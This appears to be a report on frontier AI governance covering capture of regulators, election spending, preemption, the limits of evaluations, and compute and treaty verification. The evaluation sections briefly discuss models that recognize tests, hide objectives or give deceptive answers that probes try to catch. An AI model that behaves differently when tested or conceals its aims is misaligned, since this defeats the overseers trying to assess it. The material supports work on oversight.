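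The interview counts measure what informed people believed, which may differ from what each channel achieved. Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through personal referrals, and their list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the EU and the American states had adopted their laws on frontier AI, so they provide little evidence of how companies treat a regulator that can fine them.

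Industries other than AI could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the business of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, any of which could lobby a central AI regulator for protection. For example, a rule that only lawyers may use AI to draft contracts would protect lawyers' fees whether or not it made anyone safer.

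### Lobbyists and election money

Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023 and that industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI were with industry.

In early 2024, only four of the experts considered donations important. By the 2026 congressional elections, AI companies and their investors were funding several super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. The fundraising figures in the first two rows below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending figures are CNBC's calculations, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The figure for Meta comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour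 $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

| Side | Main known donors | Raised or announced | Spent on federal races by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: one federal framework instead of differing state rules | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $125 million | About $34 million |
| Public First Action and other groups that want stronger safeguards | Anthropic, which gave half of Public First Action's money | $80 million for Public First Action | About $39 million |
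| Meta's own committees | Meta | $65 million | Aimed at state races |

These totals are uncertain. CNBC put all spending by such groups on federal candidates at about $78.5 million, more than the table's two amounts combined. *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (UA.News, 2026) gives $36 million for looser regulation and $25.6 million for tighter oversight. On either count, AI groups accounted for less than 3% of the $3.1 billion that independent groups spent on these elections. The sums are also small for the donors. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $125 million in little more than a day.

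The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost 35% to 39%, even though his side spent more. In South Carolina, two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million backing a Senate candidate who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress.

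These results tell us little about what voters think of AI, because Leading the Future planned to run its ads on subjects such as immigration and the economy. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development. The spending may have more effect on legislators than on voters. A legislator who watches a colleague face $8 million of hostile ads may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and there is no way to count the bills dropped for this reason.

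Anthropic's money supports stricter rules but deserves the same scrutiny. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would then have to pay to catch up. Such a law might still benefit the public.

### Depending on companies for information

Regulators also rely on developers to explain the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make AI especially prone to regulatory capture. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have the most data. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

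This problem might show up in the public comments that American agencies collect before they write rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests related to AI, then compared who cited what. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's.

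At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research about eight times as often as companies did. Companies did not cite their own work reliably more often than others cited theirs, but 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet been peer reviewed.

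Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry captures AI policy. That seems right, but industry could still capture it through other channels. A company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need for citations in a public comment, and a citation doesn't show whether an official believed the cited material.

### Staff who change sides

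Some experts told Wei and colleagues that the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, was not yet a major problem. Others expected it to become one as soon as rules took effect, because the officials who write the first rules will have the contacts and knowledge that companies want. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped the company.

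The danger exists even without bribes, because an official who hopes to work at Halden, the fictional company with the virus model, may avoid annoying it without thinking of this as a favor.

Ziosi and the 17 others who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study of California's law show how quickly people change jobs. Besides the two who went to Anthropic and OpenAI, two had joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving by the time the study was published, and one had joined the California Office of Emergency Services. The last move probably helped the public, because the office has little AI expertise and gained someone who had just studied its new duties.

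Regulators need people from industry. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and a better view of what companies do. Rather than exclude these people, the law could make officials wait before taking a job with a company they supervised. The government would have to pay them during the wait, or few experts would take jobs as regulators.

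### What a new government can change

A new government can change an institution substantially without closing it. President Biden's administration founded the American AI evaluation institute, and President Trump's has renamed it twice. At the first renaming, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, FedScoop reported. According to NIST, the institute's mandate now includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

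Who directs the center's staff may matter more than its name. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026, citing two former officials, that the center's officials had now been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Neither this change nor the earlier halt to publishing model assessments needed a vote in Congress.

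State laws are harder to remove, but Congress can override them through preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for Congress to preempt state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future urged Congress to adopt the framework.

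The November 2026 elections made it less likely that Congress will override state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on The Associated Press's race calls. They will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) considers a broad override unlikely because Democrats have generally wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Maria Cantwell, the senator expected to lead the committee responsible for AI bills, has opposed overriding state laws. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to prohibit preemption.

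Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, including a strict federal law, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, none of which had become law by late November. The state laws are safer for now mainly because neither party can change much alone. The remaining danger is that Democrats accept some preemption in exchange for something else, perhaps in a spending bill that Congress has to pass.

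A state can also reverse its own legislation. WilmerHale notes that Colorado repealed and replaced its AI law, the first comprehensive one passed by a state. The original law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and lending.

### The promise to pause

Voluntary promises are even easier to undo, because the company that made them can rewrite them. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until a new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

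A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company pauses, a careless one may reach the most dangerous capabilities first. But if every developer makes the same exception and none is far ahead, nobody will pause.

Suppose two competing AI developers must each choose whether to pause or continue development. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each, whatever the other does, so both would pause and get 3.

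Only an outside authority can impose that penalty on both companies. California's law does so only weakly. A large developer must follow its published framework, including any promise to pause, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and the developer can remove the promise if it publishes a justification. A national law also may not reach a developer in another country.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

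Governments often fear that companies will leave if their rules are too strict. Pollution rules offer some evidence for this. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties with strict air-pollution rules to counties without them. Over 15 years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of this production probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller.

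Europe's privacy law also had drawbacks. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been bad for users' privacy. The result also applies more to small developers than to frontier companies, and the American state laws exempt companies with little revenue from the heavier duties.

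The opposite argument is that a large market exports its rules. *Trading Up* (Vogel, 1995) described how California's strict car-emission standards spread elsewhere because carmakers wanted to keep selling in California. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) explained that the EU needs a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules to do the same. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

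Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer can easily switch off a feature in Europe, and in 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation. But training a separate model for each country would be extremely expensive. Rules about how developers train, secure and test a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about particular features.

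Moving its headquarters wouldn't help a developer much either. The EU's rules cover any general-purpose model offered in the EU, and New York's law covers models deployed in the state. A factory can move to a lax county and keep its customers, but a developer can escape these rules only by giving up its customers in those places. Suppose a company with $40 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in Europe. Even if compliance required 300 people at $400,000 each, it would cost $120 million a year, or 1.5% of the company's European turnover.

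A country that brought the developer only $40 million couldn't demand that much by itself. But it could copy the EU's rules, because the developer would already have done most of the work to comply with them.

Companies may still threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, and a year later signed SB 53, which doesn't require them. His main stated objection was that SB 1047 focused on the size of models instead of how people use them, so we can't tell how much OpenAI's warning influenced him.

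So far, American states have copied California more than they have undercut it. New York and Illinois adopted most of its law, and Illinois added an audit requirement that California had left out. But these are only three states, all with Democratic governors, so others may not follow.

### The race with China

Leading the Future wants national rules that help the United States win the AI race against China. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly use this race as a reason to avoid regulation. The race is a stronger argument against some rules than against others.

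Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers. A testing rule that delays every American release by one month, without slowing research on the next model, would cut the lead to seven months and no further. A rule that slows American research by 10% would set developers back about 1.2 months every year, so if Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead would disappear in less than seven years. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to slowing research in one country alone, but a weak objection to requiring incident reports or audits.

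Some rules would serve both safety and competition. A duty to secure model weights, for example, would protect the lead, because a Chinese company that stole the weights of Halden's best model would catch up at once. Access to chips probably affects the race more than paperwork does, and the Commerce Department has approved chip sales to China, which congressional Democrats are investigating. Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public AI services, though it has focused heavily on political content.

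### What could protect a regulator

Two of the protections suggested for a public evaluator, a fixed term for its director and funding from an industry levy, have weak points. A fixed term gives the director little protection unless the law also stops the president from dismissing them without good cause. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued, even though statutes protected them. Congress therefore can't rely on such a law alone to protect a director.

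If a levy funds the agency, the legislature should set the rate, because an agency that negotiates its fees with five companies has a new reason to please them. Secure funding doesn't help if the agency's own leader wants to stop its work. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told staff to stop almost all work and declined to request the next payment.

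Public records also protect regulation, because no later government can take back a report that thousands of people have copied. This protection works only if the law sets a date for publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. If a statute had required publication within 60 days, keeping it secret past that deadline would have been illegal.

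Someone must still be able to enforce that deadline when the government won't. Since 1970 the American Clean Air Act has allowed citizens to sue polluters, and to sue the federal environmental agency when it fails to do something the law requires. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of their AI laws, so enforcement depends mostly on one elected official in each state. They could allow lawsuits that only seek to make a developer or agency follow the law, and exclude damages so as not to attract opportunists. Federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but state courts can be more flexible.

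Overlapping authorities probably give the best protection, provided that one political decision can't disable them all. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each have an independent 30% chance of giving up enforcement within ten years. The chance that all three give up is then only 2.7%. But if there is also a 20% chance that Congress overrides all three laws, the chance that none of them is enforced rises to about 22%. If the European Commission, which Congress can't override, also has an independent 30% chance of giving up, the chance of losing all four enforcers is about 7%.

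These numbers are invented, but they show why a fourth state would add less protection than a regulator outside the United States. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI and the Commission demanded information, and neither had to wait for the US federal government to act. Overlapping regulation does make developers answer similar questions several times, but regulators can reduce that burden by sharing forms and definitions, as long as each keeps its own power to enforce.

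## Which parts of regulation wait on technical research?

A regulator with ample funding, independence and the power to impose large fines may still be unable to enforce a duty because nobody knows how to measure whether a company has met it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. American guidance has the same gap, since NIST's risk management framework calls for documented tests but does not specify how much testing is enough.

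Technical safety research doesn't automatically fill this gap. Suppose a company publishes a training method that halves the rate of successful jailbreaks. Models become safer, but a regulator still needs to know whether the remaining rate is low enough, whether the result applies to the version on sale, and whether anyone outside the company can check it. Researchers in technical AI governance try to answer questions like these.

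### A map of the missing tools

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describe three ways technical work can help people who govern AI. It can identify where they need to intervene, for instance by tracking progress in AI-generated video to predict a rise in deepfakes. It can help them assess their options, since the choice between a register and a disclosure duty may depend on technical details. And it can create means of enforcement, such as tests an auditor can run without seeing inside a model. The paper leaves out work that only makes AI systems safer or better, which it assigns to other fields.

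They arrange the open problems in a grid. The rows are six capacities governance needs, and the columns are four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Four of the capacities apply to each target separately, while operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply to all targets at once. The examples below use Halden, the invented company with the virus model.

| Capacity | Example | What is missing |
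|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Measuring how much Halden's model helps an amateur | A way to tell whether testers have found most of what the model can do |
| Access | Letting an auditor study the model's internals without being able to copy them | Established methods that protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's tests |
| Verification | Proving that customers use the same model that the auditor tested | Proofs that are cheap enough for the largest models |
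| Security | Building chips that reveal whether someone has tampered with them | Evidence that the protection works on AI chips against well-equipped attackers |
| Operationalization | Turning "appropriate safeguards" into a requirement that engineers can test | An agreed measure and a passing score |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Predicting which dangerous abilities the next models will have | Reliable forecasts |

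Even a duty that sounds simple can require new technology. For example, a legislature might order companies to remove harmful images from public training datasets. LAION-5B, a large dataset, contains the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves. If its maintainers delete the addresses of harmful images, anyone can find those images by comparing the old list with the new one.

Some of the capacities also conflict. Giving auditors more access to a model helps them find faults but makes security harder, because they can also leak more. Reuel and colleagues therefore don't expect regulators to use every tool in the catalog together.

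Several AI rules depend on technical work that researchers have not finished. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compared European, American and Chinese rules with the tools available at the time. The EU's AI Act calls for attention to bias in the training data of high-risk systems, but researchers have no generally accepted definition of fairness. The US government had ordered companies to report large training runs, although nobody had a method to verify whether one was under way. That order is no longer in force, but the laws that use compute thresholds face the same difficulty.

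### From a legal duty to a measurement

Article 55 also requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). To apply this to Halden, a regulator needs a definition, a test, an estimate of the test's error, and a rule for acting on the result.

The EU's code of practice gives part of the definition. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Halden's virus model clearly falls under the first. The code also calls for measurable risk tiers, but *Global AI Governance Overview* finds too little guidance on turning them into a working system. The code is voluntary, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, but developers may rely on it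 to show compliance until harmonized standards exist.

Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Many safety-critical industries define their limits by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify what a model can do but not how much harm would follow. For example, one framework that Stelling and colleagues graded refers only to "severe public safety risks", without giving a probability or a measure of severity.

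Many companies also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the best model already on the market, it rises with every release. Suppose each new model may raise an amateur's chance of success by at most 5 percentage points, and each raises it by 4. After ten releases the chance has risen by 40 points, yet no developer has exceeded the limit. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but a developer could then object that withholding its model achieves little when a rival's model gives the same help.

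Scientists can describe these choices but can't settle them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) makes this point about another clause in the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. To apply it, someone must choose what to measure, how to balance several measures, which data to use and what score is acceptable. Each choice affects which errors matter most and who bears the risk. For a virus, it seems better for a public authority, rather than Halden, to make such choices.

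The evaluator then needs a test. The option that takes the fewest resources is an exam in which the model answers questions about biology, but a model can know a lot of biology without being much use to an amateur. A trial with human volunteers is closer to the legal question because it measures what people can do with the model's help. The evaluator could give one group the model and another group only the internet, ask both to plan a harmless task about as difficult as the dangerous one, and have experts grade the plans without knowing who had help. Reuel and colleagues note that such experiments are valuable but less common because they take so many resources. Nobody can run a realistic trial of the harm itself, so experts have to judge what the results on a harmless task imply about a real weapon.

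Now suppose that Halden's evaluator recruits 100 volunteers for each group. Ten succeed with the internet alone and 16 succeed with the model, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.16 × 0.84/100) ≈ 0.047

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15 points. The model may give no help at all, or it may more than double an amateur's chance of success. To narrow the margin to 3 points either way, the evaluator would need about 960 volunteers in each group, and Halden might have a newer model before the trial ended.

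That interval covers only random error. The volunteers may be less determined than a real attacker, or worse at using the model, and recruiting more of them wouldn't correct for either difference.

Tests of the safeguards have similar limits. If Halden's testers make 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence). This figure applies only to attacks like those they tried, so an attacker with a new method could still succeed every time.

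Finally, the regulator must decide which result triggers action. Suppose it requires extra safeguards when a model adds more than 5 points to an amateur's chance. Halden's trial found an increase of 6 points, with an interval from −3 to 15. Halden can release the model without extra safeguards if the regulator has to prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if Halden has to prove that it stays below. The burden of proof therefore matters more here than the measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers voluntarily added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

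Even a perfect trial would not give the regulator the risk that Article 55 refers to. In a simple model, the expected harm from misuse each year is

*N* × Δ*p* × *H*

where *N* is the number of people who try, Δ*p* is the increase in each one's chance of success, and *H* is the harm if one succeeds. The trial estimates only Δ*p*. If *N* could be anything from 1 to 100, the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and no test of the model can reduce that. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of *N*, but Halden doesn't.

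### Why passing a test proves little

If a model does something dangerous in a well-run test, lawyers can use the result to show that the model is capable of it. A test in which the model does nothing dangerous is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because results can change with the wording of a request, the tools available to the model, and how long evaluators keep trying. Reuel and colleagues therefore describe behavioral tests as giving only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm.

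Testers can't fix this by trying every possible input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Testers have to choose which inputs to test, and an attacker may try others.

A test may also fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. A benchmark might measure whether a model can answer questions about network security when the regulator wants to know whether an agent will break into a company's network. Most tests cover the model alone, but customers connect it to email, databases and other agents. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release.

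Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioral tests are often good enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a certain ability, but can't show that it has no hidden objective. A model with a hidden objective may give the same answers throughout the test as a model without one.

They use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law relies on and the access outside evaluators usually get. Of the seven laws and policies they compare, they rate California's SB 53 the worst, and they find that better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55. These ratings depend on their interpretation of what each law presumes. SB 53 doesn't require developers to prove that their models have no hidden objectives, and an auditor can check much of what it does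 require.

Looking inside a model may eventually help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Among a million answers, a probe that catches 95% would flag 950 deceptive answers and 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. The alarms would help investigators choose which answers to examine, but they would be poor proof that a company broke the law. Evaluators also need access to a model's internals to use probes, and they rarely get it. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

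Regulators approve drugs and aircraft even though no safety test proves the absence of danger, which is a good argument against laws that demand certainty. However, a drug trial can recruit patients similar to those who will take the drug, so doctors can learn something about future patients from its error rates. Nobody can draw a similar sample of the attacks on AI models that people will invent next year. A sensible law would let a bad test result trigger a duty automatically, but would still require developers to monitor their models after release when the result is good.

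### Is this the model that the auditor tested?

An evaluation has little legal value if the developer then sells a different model. An inspector with a copy of the weights can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the file on Halden's servers has the same hash as the file the auditor tested, the weights are the same. This works today, but only for someone with access to the servers. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't tell which file produced its answers.

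A useful check has to cover the whole system, including its settings, and not just whether the weights match. A product like ChatGPT may combine several models with filters that block certain requests and answers, so Halden could keep the audited weights and switch off a filter.

Reuel and colleagues describe a possible remedy that uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which program they are running. The auditor would test the whole system inside such an environment and publish a certificate in a register. Every answer to a customer would come with a certificate that the customer's software could compare with the one in the register. If Halden changed anything, the certificates would no longer match.

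Nvidia has built such an environment into its H100 chip, but when Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024, outside experts had done little testing of it, and researchers had found weaknesses in older versions for ordinary processors. Running everything this way would also be expensive. Developers update their systems often, so the certificate might stop matching the system long before the next audit. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, could do a similar job but are too slow for the largest models.

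Simpler tools are closer to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. According to the paper, identifying which account sent a request and which data center handled it is already feasible, but using the energy consumed by each request as evidence is speculative. Account records would help to trace someone who misused Halden's model, but wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

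### Counting computation

A developer can easily check its model against the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the American state laws. Training many language models takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A regulator with the developer's records can repeat this calculation but can't tell from it whether the developer left out another training run.

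Inspectors can use compute accounting to find a missing training run. They work out how much computation a data center could have done, subtract the computation they can confirm, and check whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation. A data center with 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for 12 training runs at the threshold.

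| Share of the computation that inspectors confirm | Unexplained operations at one data center | Unexplained operations at ten such data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 95% | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 99.5% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |

Inspectors can rule out a secret run at one data center by confirming 95%, but with ten data centers they would have to confirm more than 99%, because a developer can spread training across sites. A fixed threshold therefore becomes harder to verify as the world builds more data centers.

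Inspectors could check a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model as training proceeds, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches between copies to see whether each copy leads to the next. If 1% of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But honest reruns can differ slightly from the original because of randomness in the computation, and a dishonest developer might design its data to fool the check. Inspectors would also need computers that both sides trust with the developer's secrets.

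These problems are less serious than they look for laws like California's, because the state can subpoena a company's records, and a large training run would be hard to hide from the company's employees and from whoever supplied the computing power. Legislators can therefore use a compute threshold without waiting for better chips.

### What a treaty would need

Two rival governments can't rely on subpoenas, and either might help its own companies cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. The inspecting side must confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared process, that these models have the properties the agreement requires, that known data centers have no unexplained activity, and that nobody is hiding other data centers.

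A rational cheater will try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation on three of the checks but only a 30% chance of detecting a hidden data center, the cheater will build a hidden data center. Spending more on the other three checks would barely help.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, each of which could contribute to all four checks. Three use equipment: security features in AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that threatens its own staff. The equipment could give stronger evidence, but much of it doesn't exist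 yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. The proposals are based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and are plausible but untested.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about what governments could do now. Most of the methods they examined need years of research, but giving inspectors access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could immediately visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. However, a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

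They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data for the chips to answer users' questions but not enough for them to join a large training run efficiently. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see the developer's code.

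Estimates of feasibility also depend on the exact design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms and gives some two ratings, because one version is much easier to build than another. Negotiators would therefore need to consult engineers before agreeing on the text.

Even with all of this, a treaty could have the wrong rules. Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors might prove that a model used less than the permitted amount of computation, or scored below a limit on a test, without knowing whether meeting either limit makes the world safer. The worked case above would still get stuck at the same points.

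### Tools without power

The strongest reason to doubt the value of this research is that governments often fail to use the tools they already have. The UK's AI Security Institute finds vulnerabilities that it can't order anyone to repair, and the American center's test results reportedly had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Better tests would not have changed either situation. The researchers largely accept this limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement by AI researchers from around the world, says that technical solutions alone "will be far from sufficient". Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will in their verification plans.

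Bans on nuclear testing have depended on both technical research and political agreement. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify an underground ban. Better seismology later made such a ban much easier to check. A treaty against all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring network has detected every test that North Korea has announced. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

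The objection therefore holds when a government could act on existing evidence but chooses not to, or when no authority has the power to act. California could widen its definition of an incident, and Illinois could choose auditors at random, without a scientific breakthrough. The objection is weaker where governments want an agreement but can't tell whether the other side would keep it, or where a court would reject the available evidence. It fails for the two highest levels of assurance in the auditing plan by Brundage and colleagues, because no law can make them feasible.

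Missing tools can also become an excuse for delay, but agreeing on a test does depend partly on data that only developers have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers to set up systems for frontier developers to report this data. If Illinois required auditors to send their test results to a public evaluator, and developers to report near misses in the same format, researchers could compare the two after a few years. They might then learn which tests predict near misses, which no laboratory can discover from its own models alone.

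## Is governance research under-resourced compared with technical safety research?

Better audits, penalties and verification tools depend on research. Governance research competes with technical safety research for many of the same donors and some of the same people. Nobody keeps a full count of either field's resources, but there are partial counts of people, grants and publications.

### People

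According to the most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, there were about 600 full-time equivalents (part-time staff count as fractions) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same person had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022, so the ratio of technical to non-technical staff seems to have fallen from 3:1 to 1.2:1.

These numbers involve a lot of guesswork. The compiler searched the web for organizations, partly with an AI research tool. He or she then looked at each one's website, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive estimate. One version of the count has 620 people at active technical organizations and 489 at non-technical ones, while another has 604 and 500. The calculations below use the first.

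By the same count, technical staff grew by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, non-technical staff would become the majority in a little over three years. But the count uses each organization's 2025 staff numbers for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 technical safety researchers in 2010. The rates therefore mostly reflect how quickly new organizations appeared. Separately, the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

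Both totals are probably too low. The lists leave out many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without using the label. One Berkeley center is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Anthropic is listed with 40 technical staff and no governance staff. Some entries are too high, though. One technical organization appears twice, and a Cambridge institute is listed with 25 people, although one of its members thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI.

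The "non-technical" category also covers much more than governance research. By the count's labels, 79 of the 489 people work in advocacy, including 20 at the campaign group PauseAI. Another 85 work at public bodies, including 50 at the EU AI Office, which has to apply the rules as well as study them.

A separate 2025 count, limited to the United States, tried to separate governance researchers from advocates by job title. It classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government-relations and communications staff as advocates. It divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion to their organization's work in each area. The count excluded government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers, and people who work on recruitment or fundraising. It found 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every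 advocate.

The person who compiled that count ran an advocacy group that was short of money, and he wanted donors to fund more advocacy. He didn't publish the list behind the numbers. He left out his own ten staff, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. But he also left out 22 people at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and including both groups gives a ratio of 3.4. The finding that researchers greatly outnumber advocates therefore doesn't depend on these omissions.

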